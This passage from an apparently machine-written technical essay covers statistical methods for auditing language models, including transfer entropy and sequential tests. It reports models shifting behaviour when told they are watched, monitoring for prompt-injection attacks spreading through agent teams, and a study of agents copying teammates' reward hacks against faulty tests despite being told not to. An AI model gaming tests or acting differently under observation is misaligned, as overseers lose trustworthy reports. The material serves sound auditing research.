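times what it would be if all the runs were independent. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.74, this factor is 7.7, so the true standard error is 2.8 times the apparent one. A test that treats the 2,000 responses as independent and aims for a 5% false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm about 48% of the time.

The tester can fix this by shuffling the labels of whole applications, which leaves 200 labels instead of 2,000. Running every application both with and without the sentence is better still, because the quality of an application then affects both conditions equally and shuffling within applications is valid.

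Paraphrases need the same care. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit, which reduces 670 scored responses to 52 units. Treating all 670 as independent could make the standard error up to 3.6 times too small. Likewise, an audit that uses ten wordings of the review sentence has only ten units of evidence about how review sentences in general affect the model.

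The right unit also depends on the question. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals based on pooled runs were about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the 99 problems tested. A within-application permutation test shows whether the sentence affects the model on the applications tested. Ten applications with 1,000 responses each could be enough to answer that question, but they would provide very little evidence about the other applications the program receives.

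An audit report should therefore give both counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a harmfulness test of Anthropic's Claude 2 that used 328 prompts and five responses to each. The model card reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But it didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience.

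Zhou and colleagues also found that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for a typical model's score on new problems by only 14%. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found repetition more helpful for comparing two models on the same questions. Question difficulty largely cancels out in that comparison, and most of the remaining noise usually comes from randomness in the answers, which averaging reduces. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could detect was about 11 percentage points. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers reduced this to between two and four points. An audit that runs each application with and without the cue is also a paired comparison, so repetition is probably more useful there than in estimating a single score.

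### A calibration study on language-model data

With a randomized cue and repeated prompts, shuffling guarantees the false-alarm rate. Tests on observational data often rely on a regression instead, and their false-alarm rates can be far from the stated level. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked this with data from language-model evaluations, testing whether the content of a response helps predict its rating once its length and other recorded features are known.

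The null experiments for CLEAR, a new method, used real text embeddings and recorded features from two datasets, OpenAssistant (human ratings of assistant replies) and Chatbot Arena (pairs of responses judged by a Mistral model). They replaced the real ratings with simulated ones that depended only on the recorded features. Content had no additional influence, so every rejection of the null hypothesis was a false alarm. At the 5% level, CLEAR rejected in 4.8% to 6.0% of replications, while some established methods rejected in up to 81%.

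CLEAR works as follows.

1. Split the data in half, and use one half to fit a model that predicts the rating from the recorded features.
2. In the other half, subtract the predicted rating from the actual one to get a residual for each response.
3. Link each response to the few responses with the most similar embeddings.
4. Multiply the residuals of each linked pair and add up the products.
5. Swap the two halves, repeat, and combine the results.

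The products average zero if content doesn't matter. If it does, similar texts tend to have residuals of the same sign, so the products are mostly positive. CLEAR doesn't require estimating how the rating depends on a 384-number embedding, a step where many competing methods can go wrong. In one simulation with 500 observations and no effect of content, a competitor falsely detected an effect in 95.6% of replications, compared with 5.4% for CLEAR. CLEAR's false positive rate reached 7.8% in a few other simulations, so it isn't perfectly calibrated.

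With the real ratings, CLEAR found that content mattered for 3,400 human-rated replies (p = 0.002) and for the Mistral model's choices between 3,000 pairs (p = 0.0008). For 1,000 mathematical solutions, p was 0.068. Each p-value summarizes 200 random splits of the same data, because a single split can be misleading. For the mathematical solutions, 117 of the 200 splits gave p-values below 0.05, so a researcher who tried only one split would more likely than not have reported a significant result.

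These tests concern mean independence, which requires only that the average output stay the same when the cue changes. This is weaker than the full independence that I(C;Y|X) = 0 implies. In the earlier example, where the sentence replaces every mark of 3 with an equal mix of 1s and 5s, mean independence holds even though one can tell from any mark whether the sentence was present. For a yes/no output the two conditions are the same, because the average is the probability of "yes", which determines the whole distribution.

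This lets the tester use CLEAR on free text. Liu and colleagues' equivalence applies whenever the variable in the rating's role has two values, so the tester can put the cue in that role and the embedded assessment in the role of content. The test then covers full independence between the cue and the embedding, given the application. If a fair coin decides the cue, the cue's average is exactly 0.5, so the tester can skip the regression in the first step.

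Liu and colleagues warn that the method can miss effects whose direction varies. If the review sentence makes assessments harsher for unusual projects and kinder for conventional ones, two harsh assessments can come from opposite conditions, and their products cancel. The tester can avoid this by linking responses only when they assess the same application.

### Null runs with a meaningless cue

A tester can check their own audit in a similar way, by running it with a cue that should have no effect. In the simplest version, all the prompts are identical, but the tester schedules and labels them as if half contained the review sentence. About 5% of these runs should give p-values below 0.05. In 100 runs, more than ten such p-values would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so they would suggest a fault, such as a model update between the two halves of the schedule. The runs can be small,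 because a valid permutation test has the right false-alarm rate at any sample size.

Another null run, which compares prompts with and without a meaningless sentence, can reveal faults that a run with identical prompts would miss. Suppose the interface stores its answer to each distinct prompt and returns it whenever that prompt is repeated. Five runs with the sentence then give five copies of one random answer, and five runs without it give five copies of another. If the model approves half the time, the two answers will differ for half of the applications, and each of those will seem to show a full bit of dependence. The permutation test will reject the null hypothesis almost every time, because the responses aren't independent draws.

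A meaningless sentence can also set off an alarm because the model reacts to any change in wording. Yang and colleagues repeated a study of racial disparities in models' recommendations for pain treatment and found five significant demographic effects. For four of the five, a meaningless edit also had a significant effect. The two effects may still differ in size, so for each prompt they subtract the change that the meaningless edit causes from the change that the demographic edit causes.

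### How many responses a consistent effect needs

G² also makes it possible to calculate how many responses an audit needs. For a table with two cue values and two decisions, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when G² exceeds 3.84. If there is a real dependence, G² approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which is shifted upward by an amount that depends on the noncentrality λ:

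λ = 2N × I, with I in nats.

For 80% power, λ has to be (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85, so the tester needs N = 7.85/(2I) responses, with I in nats. In the running example, I is 0.0073 bits, or 0.00506 nats, so the tester needs about 780 responses, half of them with the sentence.

For a shift of δ around an average rate p, the approximation from the first section turns this into

N ≈ 31.4 × p(1 − p) / δ².

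The table applies this to effects of the size that earlier audits found, assuming a base rate near 50%.

| Shift in percentage points | Effect of that size | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | Notice of a formal safety evaluation (Garg and colleagues) | 410 |
| 10 | Review sentence in the running example | 780 |
| 7.1 | Notice that a safety team reviews responses (Garg and colleagues) | 1,560 |
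| 5 | Earlier verdicts in the conversation (Temkit) | 3,100 |
| 3.7 | Minority religion in a loan application (Arcuschin and colleagues) | 5,700 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of responses needed to detect it. The same shift is easier to detect when the base rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, detecting an increase from 0% to 10% takes only about 110 responses.

Using a placebo increases the number of responses the test needs. In the earlier example, detecting the six-point difference between the placebo and the cue takes about 2,100 responses instead of 780.

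For a nearly deterministic model, running each application under both conditions greatly reduces the number of queries needed. Suppose the sentence changes a tenth of applications from rejected to approved and never affects the others. McNemar's test reaches the 5% level once six applications have changed in the same direction and none in the other. About 80 applications, or 160 responses, give an 80% chance of finding six. The shift is again ten points, but each changed decision is direct evidence of an effect, whereas most changes are noise when a model decides at random.

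### When the direction differs between prompts

The figure of 780 applies when the sentence pushes most applications the same way. The standard test for combining many such tables, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, adds the signed differences, so increases for some applications cancel decreases for others. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) notes that the test relies on strong assumptions about the variables' distributions.

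To find effects in any direction, the tester can compute G² for each application and add the results, which are never negative and so can't cancel out. Adding them also adds noise. With 1,000 applications and no effect, the total has a standard deviation of about 45, while the effect in the running example would raise it by an average of only 7.85 with 780 responses. Reaching 80% power requires a λ of about 116, and therefore about 11,500 responses.

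The number of queries needed depends on how many applications the tester uses. The table keeps the average dependence at 0.0073 bits and divides the responses equally among the applications. Its figures come from the chi-squared approximation, so the last row is a rough estimate. The test should use shuffling instead.

| Applications | Responses in total | Responses per application |
|---|---|---|
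| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 11,500 | about 12 |

Using fewer applications reduces the number of queries, but the result covers fewer of the situations the model will face. Large effects in opposite directions are much easier to find. In the earlier example, approval falls from 75% to 25% for half of the applications and rises from 25% to 75% for the other half. Four responses to each of 1,000 applications would almost certainly reveal that effect.

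### The theoretical bounds from 2025

The tester in these calculations chooses which applications to run and how often. Seyfried and colleagues, in work presented at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, studied the harder case in which records arrive at random and the tester can't request a particular prompt. Their test has to distinguish I(C;Y|X) = 0 from I(C;Y|X) ≥ ε with probability at least 2/3, whatever the distribution of prompts, cues and outputs. Either answer is acceptable for values between 0 and ε.

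The general upper bound is the largest of several terms that depend on ε and on the number of possible prompts, cues and outputs. For a two-valued cue, a two-valued output and K prompts, the dominant term at the values of interest here is

√2 × K^(7/8) / ε.

With 1,000 prompts this is about 600/ε. Setting ε to the running example's 0.00506 nats gives about 120,000 samples, which is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the bound omits constants and logarithmic factors. Seyfried and colleagues' lower bound gives about 420/ε for the same case. With only two cue values and two outputs, the two bounds therefore differ by at most constants and logarithmic factors, and no other test could use far fewer samples in the worst case.

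The test needs repeated prompts, which are scarce. Seyfried and colleagues take two records of the same prompt and combine the cue from one with the output from the other to learn what the data would look like under independence. The combined record keeps the prompt's influence on each variable but removes any direct link between them. A prompt that makes up a share p of the records supplies such pairs at a rate proportional to p², so a prompt that is ten times rarer supplies a hundred times fewer. The test still has to detect the dependence even if it occurs only in rare prompts.

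Part of the increase from 780 to 120,000 comes from detecting effects that differ in direction between prompts, which a simple pooled test would miss at any sample size. The rest comes from waiting for rare prompts to recur and from the omitted constants. A tester who can query the model avoids the wait by running each prompt equally often. The number of responses then grows roughly with √K/ε instead of K^(7/8)/ε, which is why 1,000 applications can need about 11,500 responses.

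It makes sense to run both kinds of test on the same responses. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the total rate is 5% or less, and the number of responses needed to detect a consistent ten-point effect rises only from 780 to about 940.

### Testing many cues

If a tester runs 20 independent tests on cues that have no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. After matching for rewording, Yang and colleagues found 5 significant results out of 120, which is no more than expected by chance, since a 5% false-alarm rate would produce six on average.

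The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 cues and a level of 0.05, each p-value has to be at most 0.0025. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It keeps the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects.

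The number of shuffles has to increase too. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005, so no cue could pass a threshold of 0.0025. That threshold requires at least 399 shuffles. Leaving out the added 1 would be worse, because it allows p-values of exactly zero, which remain significant after any correction. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, where about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect.

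A stricter threshold also requires more responses. For a ten-point shift, the number per cue rises from 780 to about 1,480. Testing 20 cues separately would take almost 30,000 responses. If the tester instead flips a separate coin for each cue and puts several cues in the same prompt, each response provides evidence about all of them. But a prompt with ten unrelated notices looks artificial, so testing a few cues at a time is probably a better compromise.

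### Stopping early

Checking the p-value after every batch and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate, from 5% to about 14% with five equally spaced checks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that continuous checking is certain to produce a rejection eventually, even if there is no effect.

They use e-processes instead, which remain valid no matter when the tester stops. An e-process works like a series of bets against the hypothesis of no effect. In the grant audit, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and flips a fair coin before each query to decide whether to add the sentence. After each response, the tester bets 10% of the current money at even odds on whether the prompt included the sentence, choosing "yes" after an approval and "no" after a rejection. If the sentence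 has no effect, each bet wins half the time and the expected amount stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1/20, so the tester can stop and report a dependence at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches 20.

With approval rates of 50% and 60%, the bets win 55% of the time. The logarithm of the money then grows by about 0.0072 bits per response, nearly the same as the mutual information. The money takes about 600 responses on average to reach 20, and 80% of audits reach that level within about 850. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires few extra responses here, but the 10% stake happens to suit an effect of this size. If the bets won only 52.5% of the time, the same stake would produce no growth. The tester can adjust the stake based on earlier responses, provided they fix each bet before learning whether the sentence was there.

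*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a sequential test of this kind for services that resell access to a model but might secretly answer some queries with a different one. When 30% of the responses came from a model of another size in the same family, the test stopped after about 28 queries on average. With an unrelated model it took about 68. When only the sampling temperature differed, the test detected the change in fewer than 1% of runs of up to 200 queries. A run that reaches the query limit without detecting a difference is inconclusive.

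*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) discusses functions that merge several sequential tests, such as one for each cue, into one valid test. The simplest is an average. If a tester starts with one unit of money on each of 20 cues and none of them has an effect, the average amount also has an expected value of at most 1. An average of 20 therefore shows that at least one cue matters. Identifying which one takes a stricter threshold for each cue. With a Bonferroni correction, the money on a single cue has to reach 400.

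## Testing whether earlier outcomes influence later answers

The tests so far treat each prompt as a separate trial. But a language model often works through many cases in one conversation, and the results of earlier cases stay in its context. Suppose the grant-grading model assesses applications one after another. After each decision, software uploads the assessment to an archive and reports success or failure. Whether the upload succeeded is irrelevant to the next application, so it shouldn't affect the next decision.

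The influence of earlier outcomes is harder to test than that of the review sentence, because the model's decisions may also depend on one another. If the model tends to repeat its last decision, and approved applications upload more reliably, approvals will often follow successful uploads even if the model ignores the upload reports. The tester therefore has to check whether the reports improve predictions of the next decision when the model's earlier decisions are already known.

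### Transfer entropy

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy to answer this kind of question. Let Y be the model's decision on the current case, Y⁻ its last k decisions, and O⁻ the last l reported outcomes. The transfer entropy from outcomes to decisions is

T(O→Y) = Σ p(y, y⁻, o⁻) log₂ [p(y|y⁻, o⁻) / p(y|y⁻)]

The numerator is the probability of the decision given both histories, and the denominator is its probability given only the earlier decisions. If the outcomes never improve the prediction, every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero. The sum is also a difference between two conditional entropies:

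T(O→Y) = H(Y|Y⁻) − H(Y|Y⁻, O⁻) = I(Y; O⁻|Y⁻)

Transfer entropy is therefore a conditional mutual information, as *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes for the case k = l = 1. The past outcomes replace the cue C, and the model's own past replaces the rest of the input X. Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction, because T(O→Y) and T(Y→O) condition on different histories.

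Conditioning on the past matters because two sequences can follow the same pattern without influencing each other. Schreiber simulated a row of coupled units and found a setting in which every unit alternated between two states. The mutual information between neighboring units was 1 bit, although they exchanged no information. The transfer entropy was zero, because each unit's own past already predicted its next state.

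Economists use the same logic in Granger causality. They predict a series from its own past, add the past of a second series, and check how much the prediction error shrinks. Lionel Barnett, Adam Barrett and Anil Seth proved in 2009 that the two measures are equivalent for Gaussian (normally distributed) variables. If V₁ is the error variance without the second series and V₂ the variance with it, then

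T = ½ ln(V₁/V₂) nats.

A second series that removes 1% of the error variance therefore has a transfer entropy of about 0.007 bits. The equivalence isn't exact for yes/no decisions, but the tester can work with counts instead.

Suppose the grant model approves 60% of cases after a successful upload and 50% after a failed one. Uploads succeed or fail at random with equal probability, and the model has no other memory. Its earlier decisions don't help predict the next one, so the transfer entropy from uploads to decisions is 0.0073 bits, the same as for the review sentence. In the other direction it is zero, because the decisions don't help predict the next upload.

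### The cost of conditioning on the past

The tester doesn't know in advance that the model has no other memory, so they might condition on the last five decisions. Five yes/no decisions have 2⁵ = 32 possible histories, each a separate stratum. With 1,000 cases, the bias formula for the plug-in estimator gives a bias of 32/2,000 = 0.016 nats, or 0.023 bits, which is three times the effect.

Each further decision in the history doubles the bias. With five past decisions, looking at the last two upload results instead of one raises the bias to 0.069 bits. With five past decisions and one outcome, reducing the bias to a tenth of the effect would take about 32,000 cases. A permutation test needs fewer because it is valid despite the bias, but the extra strata still add noise, which raises the number of cases needed for 80% power from 780 to about 2,500.

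One remedy is to summarize the history as the number of approvals among the last five decisions. This count has only six possible values, so the bias falls to 0.004 bits. The summary works if the model's next decision depends on how many recent decisions were approvals and not on their order.

Conditioning on too few past decisions is also a mistake. Suppose the model repeats its decision from two cases ago 80% of the time, perhaps because applications alternate between two departments. Suppose also that each upload report arrives one case late, and that uploads succeed exactly when the decision was an approval. The latest report then reveals the decision from two cases ago. If the tester conditions only on the last decision, the transfer entropy is 1 − H(0.8), or 0.28 bits, even though the model ignores the reports. Conditioning on the last two decisions reduces it to zero. For this reason,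 *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) recommends an unlimited history in theory, but accepts that any real estimate must use a finite one.

To choose k, the tester can lengthen the history until adding more decisions no longer improves predictions of the model's decisions on cases held out for this purpose. Choosing the k with the highest transfer entropy would favor values where noise happens to inflate the estimate. If the language model has no memory between conversations, the tester can also limit k by keeping conversations short. In a six-case conversation, for example, at most five earlier decisions can influence a later one.

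### Surrogates and drift

A p-value requires surrogates, which are artificial sequences used to find what the estimate would be without any influence. Making them by shuffling the upload results across the whole log assumes that each result is an independent draw. But failures come in runs, for example during a network outage, and the model's decisions may too. Two unrelated sequences with long runs can line up by chance much more often than their shuffled versions do, so the test raises too many false alarms.

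Three kinds of surrogate are safer:

- Rotation moves the whole sequence of results forward by a random number of cases and wraps the end around to the beginning. The runs survive, but the results no longer line up with the decisions.
- Swapping pairs the results from one conversation with the decisions from another. It needs many conversations of similar length.
- Shuffling within histories exchanges results only between cases that follow the same recent decisions. It preserves the link between decisions and later uploads, but breaks up runs of failures.

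Rotation and swapping also break any influence of the decisions on the uploads, so they can give misleading thresholds if such an influence exists.

Drift is a problem for most of these methods. Transfer entropy assumes that the sequences are stationary, meaning that the same probabilities apply throughout. Suppose that 80% of uploads succeed and the model approves 80% of applications in the first half of a long log. Both rates fall to 20% in the second half, because the archive became unreliable in the same week that weaker applications started to arrive. Uploads and decisions are independent within each half.

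| Decisions in the history | Apparent transfer entropy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.096 bits |
| 1 | 0.049 bits |
| 5 | 0.013 bits |

Accounting for the model's own past decisions helps, because the tester can usually tell from five recent decisions which half of the log a case comes from. In the running example, though, the apparent effect is still nearly twice the real one. Rotation doesn't solve the problem, because most rotations misalign the two halves and give lower values than the real data. The tester can instead analyze the halves separately or shuffle results only within short stretches of the log. Swapping results between conversations also works if they all drift in the same way and the tester keeps each result at its original position.

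### Shared drivers and joint effects

In the drift example, time is a shared driver, meaning that it affects both sequences. Schreiber found a larger transfer entropy from heart rate to breathing than the reverse in a sleeping patient with breathing pauses, but noted that the two could both be responding to an external trigger. If the tester has a record of the driver, adding it to the condition removes the problem. An unrecorded driver can create the appearance of transfer no matter how long the log is.

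A chain of influences can mislead in a similar way. If agent A influences agent B, and B influences C, the transfer entropy from A to C is positive even though C never sees A's messages. Conditioning on B's past as well reduces it to zero. The measure with this added conditioning is called conditional transfer entropy, or causation entropy.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, raise an objection that more data and better records don't resolve. In their example, adapted to the grant model, the model keeps its last decision after a successful upload and switches after a failed one.

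| Last decision | Last upload | Next decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Success | Approve |
| Approve | Failure | Reject |
| Reject | Success | Reject |
| Reject | Failure | Approve |

If all four rows are equally common, the approval rate is 50% whether the upload succeeded or failed, so the upload alone doesn't help predict the next decision. The last decision alone doesn't help either. Together they determine the next decision, and the transfer entropy from uploads to decisions is 1 bit. James and colleagues argue that it is wrong to say this bit came from the uploads. One could equally condition on the uploads first and attribute the whole bit to the last decision.

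This example is less of a problem for an audit than it sounds, because the tester wants to know whether the decision depends on the upload report, and it does. Comparing the two approval rates would have missed that dependence. The objection applies to interpreting the number as an amount of information that flowed from one place to another.

Their second example is more worrying for audits of agent teams. Suppose a model approves exactly when two teammates report different results, and each result is an independent fair coin flip. The transfer entropy from either teammate is zero, so a tester who checks them one at a time finds no influence. Conditioning on the other teammate's result raises each transfer entropy to 1 bit, but adding the two overstates the total influence as 2 bits, when the decision contains only 1 bit.

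James and colleagues explain that conditioning removes information the sources share and adds information that only their combination provides. Removing shared information can also hide an influence. If two teammates always report the same result and the model follows it, the conditional transfer entropy from each is zero, because the other's report already provides the same information. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) describes a partial check that compares transfer entropy with a variant called intrinsic transfer entropy. If the two are equal, there are no joint effects.

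### Conversations as Markov chains

A study of language models shows how much a shared driver can matter. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) persist from one answer to the next. They built 100 conversations for each pair of model and dataset, using three open models and six datasets, and labeled whether each answer showed the behavior.

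They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their measure is the trace of the table of transition probabilities:

trace = P(present|present) + P(absent|absent) = 1 + P(present|present) − P(present|absent)

A trace of 1 means that the last answer doesn't help predict the next one. The mean was 1.31, so a behavior was on average 31 percentage points more likely after an answer that showed it than after one that didn't. Refusal persisted most, with traces of 1.57 and 1.59 on its two datasets, and hallucination least, with 1.12 and 1.13. For one refusal dataset, the average transition probabilities imply about 0.21 bits of mutual information between consecutive answers. This figure measures dependence on the model's own past answers, so it isn't a transfer entropy.

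However, Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before, and similar questions tend to get similar answers even when earlier answers have no influence. Suppose a model refuses 90% of questions on one topic and 10% on another, regardless of its earlier answers. If each conversation stays on one topic and the two topics are equally common, the trace is 1.64, which is higher than either of the actual refusal results.

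When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the mean trace fell to 1.06. They conclude that changes of topic remove the carryover. We would also expect this fall if much of the original effect came from the questions.

A further analysis compares one Llama model's answers to the same question after different preceding answers, which separates these explanations better. The traces range from 1.03 to 1.20, with a mean of about 1.10. Some carryover remains when the question is fixed, but it is about a third of the headline figure. This comparison is rough because the headline figure averages three models. The preceding answers also arose naturally, so the conversations may have differed in other ways.

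Simhi and colleagues also found that the last answer had by far the largest influence, but the answers two and three turns back still had a small one. This suggests that similar audits could start with a history of about three decisions.

The method needs only a model's answers, so the researchers applied it to two closed models on the hallucination and sycophancy datasets. The traces were 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. These conversations used the similarity ordering, so the same doubt applies to these results.

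### Transfer entropy between speakers

The Markov chain reduces each answer to a yes/no label. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, estimate transfer entropy from the full text. Their measure, semantic transfer entropy, uses a separate language model to predict what one speaker says next:

T = average of [log p(next message | whole conversation) − log p(next message | conversation without the source's messages)]

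To get the second probability, they block the estimating model's attention from the next message to the source's messages. Deleting those messages would also change how the model represents everything after them.

In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the transfer entropy from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction. In 133 recorded counseling sessions, it averaged 1.62 from therapist to client in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones. The difference fits the theory behind the style of counseling used, in which a good therapist follows the client's lead.

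A tester could use the same method to check whether an upload report makes a model's next written assessment more predictable. The tester would need full access to the estimating model but only text from the audited one, so the test would still be black-box.

The absolute numbers are less trustworthy than the comparisons. The estimate equals the true transfer entropy plus the estimating model's error with attention blocked, minus its error with full attention. The model was probably never trained with attention blocked in this way, so the first error could be large and the estimate too high. Goodall and colleagues report that blocking and deleting give different results, and that values from different estimating models aren't comparable, but their main findings held for three estimating models.

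They also note that any causal interpretation assumes no drift, no hidden shared driver, and an estimating model that captures the relevant dependencies. A conversation that moves from greetings to a request for money clearly drifts. When these assumptions are in doubt, they recommend calling the measure "directed predictive coupling".

### Monitoring teams of agents

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov et al., 2026) applies conditional transfer entropy to teams of language-model agents while they work, to detect attacks that start with one agent and spread to others. Such an attack might start with a malicious instruction hidden in a document. The method uses logs and doesn't use the agents' internal activations.

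1. Sort the events of each turn into four channels: messages, shared memory, tool use, and execution data such as delays and errors. Each event has a source agent and a target agent.
2. Convert each event into a short list of numbers. For text, this is based on an embedding.
3. For each target agent and channel, keep a running average of past behavior.
4. Estimate the mutual information between the source's current signal and the target's current behavior, given the target's running average from before this turn.
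5. Assemble the estimates into a matrix of who influences whom. Raise an alarm when influence grows and the matrix's two largest singular values, which describe its strongest patterns of spread, move closer together. Further checks on the paths, channels and duration must support the alarm.
6. Identify the agents that started, relayed and amplified the attack.

Step 4 uses a Gaussian copula, which replaces each number by its rank and treats the ranks as if they came from a normal distribution. The conditional mutual information can then be computed from a table of covariances, without counting or nearest neighbors. When each side is a single number, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats, where ρ is the correlation that remains after accounting for the target's past. A correlation of 0.1 gives about 0.007 bits. The calculation adds less than 1% to the running time, but it detects only dependencies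 that appear as correlations between ranks, so it would miss the model that switches its decision after a failed upload.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios, of which 558 were attacks. They ran each scenario in four frameworks for agent teams, which gave 2,908 traces. The table shows the results of replacing only the influence estimate. AUROC measures how well the scores separate attack traces from harmless ones.

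| Influence estimate | AUROC | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.748 | 53.4% | 57.5% |
| Mutual information, no conditioning | 0.797 | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| Full conditional transfer entropy | 0.908 | 75.2% | 69.6% |
| Complete CASPIAN | 0.906 | 79.0% | 74.3% |

Conditioning on the target's past accounts for most of the improvement, raising AUROC from 0.797 to 0.908. The faster approximation in the complete system doesn't improve AUROC, but it detects more attacks, and earlier, at a low false-alarm rate. The traces aren't all independent, since the same scenarios recur in four frameworks and 258 of the attack scenarios reuse 69 tasks. Intervals that treat traces as independent are therefore probably too narrow, although the gain from conditioning is large.

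Venkatesh and colleagues call these influences "causal" in a predictive sense, meaning that one agent's activity helps predict another's behavior beyond what the second agent's past does. Their score uses the source's signal from the same turn, while Schreiber's definition uses an earlier one. If a user's new instruction reaches two agents in the same turn, both may change their behavior, and the target's past doesn't account for that.

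The benchmark provides some check on causation because its designers chose where each attack entered. In the best setting, CASPIAN identified the right starting agent in 86.0% of the attacks, and correctly identified all the starting, relaying and amplifying agents in 50.9%. But good detection of attacks doesn't show that a positive score in an ordinary conversation is evidence of influence. Showing that would require a test with a known false-alarm rate.

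### Inserting randomized outcomes

A tester who can run the model can avoid most of these problems by controlling the history. In the grant example, the tester flips a coin before each case to decide whether to report a successful or failed upload, whatever really happened. As with the review sentence, random assignment rules out a common cause behind the reported outcome and the later answer.

The tester also no longer needs the 32 histories, because randomization again makes the simple mutual information between the last report and the next decision a lower bound on the transfer entropy. With 1,000 cases, the estimate from this single table has a bias of 0.0007 bits, instead of 0.023 with the histories. To get a p-value, the tester flips the coins again and recomputes the estimate, as in the conditional randomization test. The tester still needs the history to detect joint effects. For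 the model that switches after failures, the simple table would show no dependence, but conditioning on the model's last decision would show one bit.

A conversation in which half of all uploads fail may be unrealistic. The tester could lower the failure rate to 5%, but detecting the ten-point effect would then take about 4,000 cases instead of 780. A better solution is branching, where the tester stops a realistic conversation just before the next case, copies it, and adds a success report to half the copies and a failure report to the other half. The copies are identical up to that report, so the tester doesn't have to choose a history length.

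Branching tests only the effect of the report that the tester changes. To find out whether the effects of failures accumulate, the tester has to randomize reports at several points. The inserted reports must also be believable. If the tester reports that a correct program failed its tests, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the failure. A report that an upload to an archive failed avoids this problem because the model can't check it.

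Temkit's runs of earlier verdicts and Gumaan's altered error messages, described above, are both controlled histories, meaning that the researcher decided what the model would see in its past.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used planted histories to test whether AI agents copy cheating from one another. The study reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In team conditions, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

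In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% cheated |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

If both conditions are equally common, the result for gpt-5.6-luna corresponds to at least 0.27 bits of dependence, more than 30 times as much as in the upload example. Vaid chose the record, so a common cause can't explain the difference.

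In a different experiment from the same study, live teammates produced the record, and 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This 90-point difference is much larger than the 52-point difference for the same model with planted records. Part of it may come from a shared driver, since teammates work on the same problem and some problems are probably easier to cheat on than others. An agent that sees only honest work is then more likely to be on a problem that few agents cheat on. Consistent with this, 33% of agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

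The same caution applies to the networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, but the other agents' exposure to cheating depended on what their neighbors did.

An accepted cheat shows later agents both the code and the news that it worked. To separate their effects, Vaid kept the code and changed the recorded outcome. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which corresponds to about 0.11 bits. This directly tests the influence of a prior outcome, though it doesn't separate the effect of the reversal from that of the penalty. Most agents still copied the cheat, so much of the influence came from the code. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of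 the agents who then saw the record still cheated.

The influence also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty from the start. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the carryover seems to require the original conversation.

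A tester who writes a planted history by hand, or attributes it to the wrong source, may underestimate how much the history influences later answers. The agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. They copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it was attributed to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when the identical code appeared as their own earlier attempt.

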